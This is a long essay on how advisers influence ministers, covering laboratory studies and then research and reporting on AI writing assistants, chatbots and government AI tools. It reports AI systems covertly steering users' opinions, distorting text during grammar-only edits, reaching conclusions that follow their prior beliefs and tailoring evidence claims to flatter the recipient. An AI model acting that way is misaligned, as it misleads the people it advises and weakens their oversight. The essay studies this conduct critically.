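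Senders conveyed less when their interests were further from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but they still conveyed more than it allows. When interests were so far apart that reports should have carried no information, about 44 per cent of reports of 5 were sent when the true number was 1. The true number behind those reports of 5 averaged 3.25, whereas it would have averaged 5 if the reports had carried no information. Receivers also relied on the reports more than the theory predicts.

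The two main explanations for the extra honesty are that people may dislike lying, or that they may think only a step or two ahead, exaggerating a little without working out how a suspicious receiver will discount what they say. The second explanation is less reassuring for a minister, because officials can get better at strategy with practice. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found the same extra honesty among Taiwanese participants, but behaviour was closer to the theory in a simplified game with only three possible numbers. This is some evidence that people are more honest partly because the game is difficult.

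Most of these experiments let senders report only a number, while officials write paragraphs. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, compared the two forms with 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each receiver guessed a hidden number between −100 and 100 and lost a dollar for every 20 points of error in one randomly chosen round. The sender knew the number and wanted the guess to be 40 points too high in some rounds and 80 in others. On the flood wall's scale of £0 to £1 million, these are biases of £200,000 and £400,000.

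The theory predicts that receivers would miss by about 46 points on average. They missed by 43.6 when senders could report only a number and by 39.0 when senders could write what they liked. Written messages therefore carried more information, but senders kept most of the benefit. In the rounds with the larger bias, writing freely raised senders' earnings by an estimated $1.16 and receivers' by 14 cents, and the receivers' gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

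A second adviser doesn't necessarily help when nobody can verify what either one claims. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private interests reported to the same receiver at the same time. Both exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. The rival departments in the reservoir example did better because each had surveys that it could withhold but not forge.

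### What people make of silence

In theory, when an adviser can hide evidence but can't forge it, the person being advised should infer that hidden evidence is bad for the adviser's case. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with pairs in which a sender could show a receiver a number or withhold it. Senders gained when receivers guessed high, and receivers gained by guessing correctly. Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was missing.

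Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and receivers treat silence as a 2.5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 will then say nothing. The average hidden number is 1.5, so receivers overrate it by one point. Many of Jin and colleagues' receivers kept making this kind of mistake unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they hid depended closely on those predictions.

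Jin and colleagues seated their participants at computer terminals and forbade them to talk, whereas a minister who notices a gap in a paper can at least ask about it. In other ways she is worse placed than the experiment's receivers, who always knew that there was a number to show. She also gets little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical, because nobody tells her afterwards what her officials left out.

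Advisers who must disclose everything can still hide information by making it complicated. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Complex Disclosure* (2018), senders had to report their number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report, for instance by breaking the number into a long string of figures for the receiver to add up. They often chose complicated reports, which was profitable because receivers made mistakes with them. A department can likewise comply with a disclosure rule and still put an awkward cost on page 90 of an annex.

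A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Regulators can tell diners that a restaurant with no hygiene certificate in its window probably has a bad one, because every restaurant has the same certificate to show. Ministers are harder to help in this way, because the submissions they receive differ so much that it is seldom obvious when something has been left out.

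### Reluctance to hand over the decision

A principal sometimes does better by letting the adviser decide. In the rubber-stamping example, a principal who keeps the decision ends up investigating everything herself and gets 0.50. If she hands the decision to an adviser whose interests match hers to the same degree, the adviser investigates everything and picks a project worth 0.80 to her. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested whether people will give up the decision for a better outcome, using a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. One participant could keep the right to choose a project or give it to another, and both then spent money on finding out what the projects were worth.

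Participants often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Those who held the right also tended to spend too much on investigating, while many of those without it spent too little, even though spending more would have increased their earnings. Both habits reduced the pair's combined earnings.

Some participants may have disliked the risk of depending on somebody else. Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) to rule this out. Participants stated the minimum effort the other player would have to make for them to hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it were two gambles that the participant should have found equally attractive. The same participants then valued the two gambles as plain lotteries. Most valued the delegation gamble more highly, which means they had been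 giving up money to stay in charge.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal checks less as her adviser improves, and these participants checked more than is optimal in the model. The extra checking lowers a principal's earnings if she has judged her adviser correctly, but it would protect her if she had overestimated how far the adviser shares her interests. However, each principal considered only one project at a time, so the experiment can't show whether people keep checking when they have many projects to review.

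### Student volunteers and small sums

The experiments support the models more on the direction of an adviser's influence than on its size, and the small sums at stake probably affect each result differently. Refusing an agenda setter in the laboratory means giving up a few dollars. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues offered villagers in India sums that ranged from trivial to very large by local standards. People refused a given share less often as the sum grew, and almost never at the highest stakes. A voter whose refusal would close her children's school may therefore have less bargaining power than a volunteer in a committee experiment. She still has some, since voters in 42 of the 111 Oregon districts rejected the first budget.

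The senders' honesty is harder to generalise to real officials. In Pittsburgh, a successful exaggeration earned a dollar or two, and the researchers matched participants at random in every round, so nobody could build a reputation. An official may stake a career on a favoured scheme, which makes exaggeration more tempting. But the same official may work for one minister for years, and will lose her trust if she discovers a false figure. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

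Omission probably works at least as well in government as in the laboratory, because ministers rarely find out what their advisers left out. Experienced politicians may be warier than undergraduate subjects, though, and they have special advisers and opponents who look for gaps.

Using students may distort the results less than using small sums. The economist Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments in which students and professionals performed the same tasks, in *Laboratory Experiments* (2015), and found that the two groups behaved broadly alike in most of them. But ministers may well differ from students in how much they value making decisions. They have usually spent years trying to win the right to decide, so they probably value it more than a student who was given it ten minutes earlier. A minister who insists on signing 80 papers a night for this reason will have little time to examine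 any of them.

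## Experiments on people who decide or write with AI help

A minister who signs 80 papers a night could use an AI system to draft her letters, summarise her files or recommend a decision. Officials gain power over ministers by doing these jobs. Researchers have tested each kind of help on volunteers, often by giving the AI system a known slant and measuring how far people's words or choices shifted towards that slant.

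### Suggestions that finish the sentence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to write a short online post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue for or against social media.

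People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good for society, and people who wrote with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Opinions also moved, but less. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far the other way. Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the slant must have caused the shifts, not just the presence of an assistant.

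Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and took only about 12 per cent whole from the model. Their posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, which Jakesch and colleagues took as a sign that its arguments had not won people over gradually. They suggested that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, but could not establish this.

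People who finished in under 160 seconds moved nearly twice as far towards the model's view in their writing as those who took four to six minutes. A minister who gets through 80 papers in four hours has three minutes for each. But participants chose their own pace, so the fast writers may have moved further because they cared less about the subject.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. About one in five of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced them.

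In two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a total of 2,582 people wrote about several public issues with biased AI suggestions. According to the abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American reported that this also happened among people who used none of the suggested text. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before the task and telling them about it afterwards, but Mor Naaman, who worked on both this study and Jakesch's, told the magazine that "nothing helped".

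In the cheap-talk models, a minister who knows that her officials always ask for £50,000 too much subtracts £50,000. The writers in these experiments apparently couldn't make that kind of correction, even after a warning. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People writing with an AI assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead judge and build on the assistant's suggestions. Someone who rejects a suggestion about cyberbullying has still spent time thinking about cyberbullying, much as a legislator who amends a clause is still working on the subject the drafter chose.

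### Asking for a light edit

A minister might avoid this influence by writing the draft herself and asking an AI system only to tidy it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the results using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning.

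The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Anthropic's model, asked to edit the grammar, reversed the reason to "the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

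Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who were free to use a chatbot, about half relied on it for much of the text. Essays that took no side were nearly 70 per cent more common among these heavy users, who were also more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice. This is weaker evidence than the editing test, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a strong opinion may have been happier to let it write.

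Experts who use AI at work may also judge differently. An outside analysis estimated that AI systems wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of the reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear or important, and gave scores a full point higher on average. Here, too, the reviewers chose whether to use AI, and generous or hurried ones may have been more likely to do so.

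### Chatbots with a slant

An adviser who leaves the writing to the principal can still choose how to present the facts. Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people discuss policy with politically biased chatbots and then divide up a public budget. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), participants' opinions and budget allocations both moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it conflicted with their party loyalties. Knowing about AI gave them weak protection, and recognising the bias gave them little. The chatbots differed mainly in what they emphasised, such as security or fairness.

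Wise and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views through emphasis alone. Participants rated American defence spending from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (raise it substantially), exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then rated it again. All the chatbots had the same budget facts. The researchers instructed one to persuade people to raise spending, another to persuade them to cut it, and a third to stay neutral. They told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to careful use of public money without naming fiscal conservatism.

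The average rating rose by 0.18 points after conversations with the chatbot that favoured higher spending, and fell by 0.44 after those with the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 after those with the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral conversation, only the chatbot that favoured higher spending had a statistically significant effect, of about 0.4 points. The drop after the neutral conversation suggests that discussing a budget can in itself change what people want from it, perhaps because the conversation brings up schools and hospitals.

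Wise and colleagues also reported a "backfire effect", in which people facing a chatbot that clashed with their values moved further away from it. Their own figures give this little support:

| Participants | Chatbot | Raised their rating | Lowered their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | For cuts | 34% | 23% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% |
| Liberals | For higher spending | 37% | 11% |
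| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% |

With 35 conservatives in each group, the difference between 34 and 26 per cent is three people. Liberals moved towards the chatbot that was supposed to repel them. Some caution is also due because the analysis covers only 336 of the 514 people recruited. The rest dropped out, lost their connection or did not exchange enough messages.

Both studies measured opinions straight after the conversation. Wise and colleagues cite a much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which some of the persuasive effect lasted for weeks. In that experiment, chatbots were most persuasive when told to pack in information, but the more persuasive ones could also be less accurate. A minister therefore has less reason to take a mass of facts as a sign that a briefing is reliable.

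### What drops out of a summary

In the formal models, the adviser hides facts because it gains from doing so. An AI system that summarises a file may lose the same facts without any such interest. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked these losses with a version of the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, a short text and told it to share the important parts with another AI system. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with each result, 100 times in a row. They ran 100 chains for each text.

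One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 names, figures, quotations and other details that Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked, about nine survived on average, with most losses in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain and the council's 6 to 3 vote in 30 per cent of them. Percentages, quotations and cautious wording disappeared fastest. Claims and hedged statements, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to grow, had a half-life of one step, so a single summary could remove about half of them.

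Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data and noted that every approach has disadvantages. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59 per cent of the final texts still mentioned trade-offs. The final texts tended to list factors to consider and no longer reported that people disagreed. A minister who reads that a question "involves several considerations" does not learn that somebody objects to the plan, and so loses a reason to call that person.

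Ghafouri and Ferrara then used texts containing four arguments about a policy, two for and two against. Arguments on both sides survived equally well, so the chain showed little political bias. But it favoured "strong" arguments, those that come readily to most people's minds. In a text about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses, the point about housing costs is strong and the point about car emissions is weak. The emissions argument kept 34 per cent of its key terms when it was the only argument in the text and 14 per cent when it appeared with the other three. Repeated summarising may therefore drop the arguments that a minister is least likely to think of herself and most needs to hear from others.

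The last step, in which the model rewrites the text for a human reader, could change its tone more than all the earlier steps. When the original was an anxious post about changing jobs, 96 per cent of the texts still read as anxious after 100 steps. After the last step, 27 per cent did, and more than half read as hopeful. An engineer's worried memo would go through the same kind of final step, though it is very different from a post about changing jobs.

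Volunteers found texts from the end of the chains more credible and better written than the originals, but less balanced, and they remembered fewer facts from them. No real file passes through 100 summaries, and any summary leaves things out. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested one model with one instruction and had no chain of human summarisers for comparison, so their results can't show whether an official would have kept the councilman's warning.

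### The same data under another name

A minister may also ask an AI system to analyse raw data, which lets the system choose the test as well as report the result. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents, systems that can write and run their own code, invented datasets in which the names changed but the numbers stayed the same. In the medical task, the agents judged whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the instructions called the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". Yang had first asked each agent which claims were more likely, and all four ranked alcohol first and the vaccine last.

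The medical records contained a real harmful effect. An analyst could find it by adjusting for patients' age and earlier illnesses. An analyst who also adjusted for later doctor's visits and medicines would make the effect shrink or disappear, because the exposure itself influenced them. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look dangerous. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent preferred the mistaken analysis:

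| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called a vaccine | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often when it hid a harm from the vaccine or invented one from alcohol. Claude Opus 4.8 made it mainly when doing so hid a harm from the vaccine. A consistent view about how to analyse vaccines or alcohol would not easily explain this pattern. Yang called the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", and it was weaker in two further tasks, about election fraud and military forecasts. The agents' conclusions in those tasks still followed their prior beliefs. For example, they reported more manipulation when the same votes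 came from "Venezuela" than when they came from "the United States".

Relying on prior beliefs isn't always a flaw. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and a human expert would also weigh new data against what is already known. But a minister who asks what a dataset shows usually wants a conclusion based on that dataset, and she may not be able to tell from the agent's report how much of the conclusion came from other sources.

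Clearer instructions helped. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, it found the vaccine harmful in 46 per cent of runs, up from 12 per cent, although it still found alcohol harmful every time. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to apply a fixed rule whatever the result, and its conclusions changed with the names only in the election task. A minister's staff could run a simple version of Yang's test by replacing the names in a dataset with neutral ones and asking the AI to repeat the analysis.

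### Advice before a decision

AI systems often flatter people and agree with them (researchers call this sycophancy), so an AI adviser might only strengthen what a minister already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this happens in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting share prices, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Each participant faced ten of these decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

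The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's first leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, with a significant decrease in ten of the 30 tasks and a significant increase in one. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people apart.

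In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that it gave good advice rather than steering people. In tasks that depended on personal preferences, people became more confident in their choices, but this doesn't rule out steering, because people who had been successfully steered would also feel confident.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. When the AI system disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. They had answered before seeing the AI system's judgement, whereas people writing with an AI assistant see suggestions while they are still forming a view. This difference may affect how often people defer to the AI system, but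 the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show whether it does.

Even partial deference can have lasting effects. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments on a simulated medical diagnosis, in which participants followed a biased AI system's wrong recommendations and then made the same kind of mistake when they worked without it. A principal who stops using a biased adviser may therefore keep making some of its errors.

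Most of these participants were online volunteers making isolated choices within minutes for a small payment. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and chose social media as the subject partly because few people have entrenched views on it. A minister often has firm views, and she has special advisers to read the draft and an opposition looking for facts the draft left out. She also returns to the same adviser every day for years. None of the experiments measured how these conditions affect an AI system's influence, which they could increase or reduce.

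Researchers have tested some officials directly, mainly for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with more than 1,300 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the civil servants were on guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit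 fraud.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for deciding where to send patrols. The officers followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of how the system reached its answers did not make them trust it more. Police officers can form their own judgement because they know the streets, whereas a minister reading about a county where she has never lived has much less to compare a recommendation with.

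## AI advisers in cabinets and ministries

Several governments now use AI systems for the kinds of work that volunteers tried in these experiments, including summarising files, analysing data and recommending decisions. Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from official announcements or from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources. Announcements are good evidence of what a government wants a system to do, but they can't show how often ministers follow its advice or what it leaves out.

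### The Emirati cabinet

On 2 September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI assistants. According to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), the assistants estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject that comes before the cabinet and compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities. They also recommend what to do and follow up on decisions at any hour. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that they will connect new topics to past cabinet decisions. The opinions that ministers get from the different assistants may not be independent of one another.

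WAM reported that the recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list can keep out forged documents and internet rumours. It also gives the people who approve it control over information, because a study left off the list can't affect a recommendation. WAM did not name those people.

At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of the Cabinet AI Advisor and AI agents. The software might only write up what ministers have agreed, or it might also prepare decisions that they approve without discussion. In the second case, one system could supply the options, the information and the draft.

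A smaller ministerial council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet. The new AI advisor will work for both. If the council misses a flaw in a proposal because the system missed it, the cabinet will then check the proposal with the same system.

In April 2026 the government renamed this body the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development (WAM, 2026). The change was part of a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for more autonomous execution and decision-making". The government could meet much of this target through routine services, such as renewing passports, without changing who advises the cabinet.

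According to WAM (2026), the council was still discussing in mid-October how to connect ministries to FedAI, the platform on which they will develop and run their agents. The cabinet approved FedAI on 25 November, along with a strategy for the whole plan. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time to develop strategies by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90 per cent. Outsiders can't judge progress on accuracy without knowing the government's estimate of its current accuracy.

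In September WAM (2026) published comments by three Emirati experts on the Cabinet AI Advisor. They expected it to support ministers without replacing their judgement. One, Sultan AlRaeesi, said its growing role called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. All three belonged to a national training programme for experts, so their comments are not an independent assessment of the system.

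### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system a minister, at least in name. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. In September 2025 parliament approved a cabinet in which Diella was minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement. In a recorded speech to parliament, its avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. Diella has no staff or budget, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for the system's decisions, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

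Almost a year later, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told them the project was still in development and its managers had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Their investigation is one of the few independent checks on any government's AI adviser.

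Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that managers there took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged the agency's director. So far nothing suggests that anyone misused Diella. But if Diella did choose the winners of tenders, the people who run it could rig a tender by changing its instructions or the bids it receives. Albania would then have moved the opportunity for corruption from procurement officials to AKSHI.

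On 8 October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees linked to Diella's appointment. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no constitutional effect of their own to review. The court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. Formal authority therefore stays with human officials, but real authority over a tender would depend on whether they examined Diella's recommendation before signing.

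### Sorting the public's replies

The British government uses an AI tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. It is one of several tools the government named after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the civil servant who usually outwits his minister in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*. In 2025 a review of the water industry attracted more than 50,000 replies. Consult grouped them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that these are the government's own figures.

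At one minute per reply, the experts could have read 1,320 replies in 22 hours, less than 3 per cent of the total, so they presumably checked a sample or checked whether the themes made sense.

In an earlier public test with the Scottish government, Consult had an F1 score of 0.76. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. If 100 replies complain about sewage in one river, a tool with this score might find 76 of them and wrongly add 24 others, or find only 63 and wrongly add three. The science department described 0.76 as "good" but wanted more evaluation before using the tool across government, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. Human analysts disagree about how to sort replies, so the score alone can't show whether Consult does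 worse than they would.

Even if an AI tool sorts every consultation reply correctly, its summary can leave out the most important one. A consultation can tell ministers things their officials don't know, and one engineer's letter about a faulty valve may matter more than 5,000 letters about water bills. A summary by theme would probably mention the bills and leave out the valve. Officials who summarise by hand can miss the same letter, and with an AI tool a special adviser could at least search all 50,000 replies for the word "valve".

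AI also makes it easier to flood consultations with responses. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that a British tool already helps people object to planning applications with AI. If campaigners can quickly produce thousands of different letters, officials can no longer judge how many people care about an issue by counting replies. Schmitz suggested limiting each citizen to one contribution.

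### Spending bids and simulated ministers

The British government also used AI to analyse departments' requests for money in its June 2025 spending review, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews. Dunn concludes that software now "helps decide" how much Britain spends on housing, schools and hospitals. The example does not fully support this conclusion, because he does not describe what the analysis involved. Software that ranked the bids by value for money could have affected the allocations far more than software that searched them for duplicated projects.

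Officials have also tried using AI to predict what ministers will think. The Spectator's *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans* (2025) reports that officials at the education department, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office had signed up to software that let them try out ideas on AI "clones" of senior politicians. The item is short, and signing up for the software doesn't mean it changed any proposal.

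An accurate simulation of a minister could save her from reading proposals she would certainly refuse. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that she would reject an option, officials may drop it before she sees it. They would think they were anticipating her wishes, so the mistake could go unnoticed, and she would have no way to correct it.

*What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) cites a trade union survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers, nearly two-thirds of whom had used AI. Nine in ten of those users said they used it only for basic administration, such as managing meetings. In a separate survey of civil servants, about 26 per cent said AI was saving them more than an hour a week.

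### The German digital minister

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks it to structure them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written as minister. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity.

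AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* argues that a digital minister's thoughts plainly affect his ministry's decisions. If the ministry doesn't count preparing those thoughts as official work, its files won't show that a chatbot contributed to a decision. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on. The government refused later, broader requests as "vexatious".

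AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots respond to requests that officials might make. In one test, a model answered emails from the offices of two German politicians, Saskia Esken of the centre-left and Friedrich Merz of the centre-right. Each office asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence.

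AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but each email also described the worries that politician's office had about regulation, and the model was instructed to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The model may have responded to those worries rather than to the politician's name. Similar changes made no difference in some other tests. Either way, a minister who mentions her view when she asks for evidence may get an answer that matches it.

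In another test, models rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power. One gave it 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a Swiss foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. AlgorithmWatch ran only small tests and did not try to measure how common these effects are.

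### Ministers who can ask someone else

Wildberger can test an idea without asking his officials. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* argues that this changes the balance between ministers and officials. A minister can ask a language model about a subject as well as commission a paper, so officials have less control over what she knows and she can challenge them better. The institute also warns that she may become attached to superficial arguments, and that her private office will find it harder to decide what she most needs to read.

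In Weber's terms, a general chatbot gives a minister much of her officials' technical knowledge but not what is in their files. It can explain how a flood wall works and what to ask about one, which helps her notice a gap in a submission. It can't tell her what her department's surveyors found last month unless somebody gives it their report. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its staff, let users upload documents, but officials usually hold those documents.

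A former senior official told Dunn that in the 1990s ministers were "prisoners of their officials", who had a "monopoly on advice". In 2020 Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, set up a data science team in Downing Street called 10DS. It was meant to inform ministers directly, so that a permanent secretary's claims could be disproved with data in front of the prime minister. Laura Gilbert, who led the team, has since argued for AI tools in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026). Sylvester reported in the *Observer* that a later government recruited 20 outside technology experts.

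10DS is more a rival group of advisers than an AI adviser. Its staff could contradict a department because they worked for the prime minister and could analyse data themselves. A minister who gets a chatbot but no such staff and no access to the department's data gains much less independence from her officials.

### Suppliers and settings

An AI system can also take over the monopoly officials used to hold. The institute warns that a model's first draft may favour some political principles over others without anyone noticing, and that an official who doesn't examine it may pass those choices on to the minister. If several departments use the same model, their papers to the minister may all contain the same assumptions.

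The people who set up the system influence its answers by writing its instructions and approving its sources. Dunn cites an instruction to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to avoid "woke" answers. Outsiders can also influence answers by publishing text that chatbots pick up. In October 2025 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots hundreds of questions about the war in Ukraine, and nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources that the researchers linked to Russian intelligence.

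Most governments also depend on foreign companies for the models or the technology around them. AlgorithmWatch and EFE name several suppliers, and Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, names some of FedAI's:

| Government | Tool | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Diella | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| United Arab Emirates | FedAI | Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and others |
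| Britain | Redbox | OpenAI, Anthropic, Accenture |
| Britain, justice ministry | ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI |
| Switzerland | GovGPT | Meta |

The Emirati government calls FedAI "sovereign", and it plans to run at least 90 per cent of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure. This protects its data and makes it harder for a supplier to switch the service off, but it doesn't remove any slant that a developer has trained into a model. Switzerland's tool uses an open model from Meta. The government can keep running the model even if Meta stops supporting it, but Meta still decided how to train it.

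Britain had more control over the AI tool Redbox than it has over a commercial chatbot, because government staff could change the software around the models. More than 6,000 people used Redbox in summer 2025, but by October the government was closing it, partly because Microsoft had made a rival product free to many departments. The government also accepts help from suppliers in bringing in expertise. In *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced $1 million from Meta to place AI specialists in government for a year, through the Alan Turing Institute.

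Jack Perschke, who runs a British AI company, told Bowie that departments should ask whether they can change or replace a system, and what happens if its price jumps or international relations worsen. He proposes shared software that lets departments swap one company's model for another's. His company could benefit from this, but the software would also let a minister's staff put the same question to two models and compare the answers.

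Whoever runs the system may also be able to see what ministers and officials ask it. Miller and Moe's committee gained by hiding what it would pay, and a minister may reveal similar information by typing her doubts into a chatbot. Dunn reports that senior officials at the science department worried that embarrassing questions to the government's internal chatbot might appear on a screen in Downing Street, because the department shared a server with the Cabinet Office. A Cabinet Office source told Dunn that they couldn't see the department's data and wouldn't have been interested anyway.

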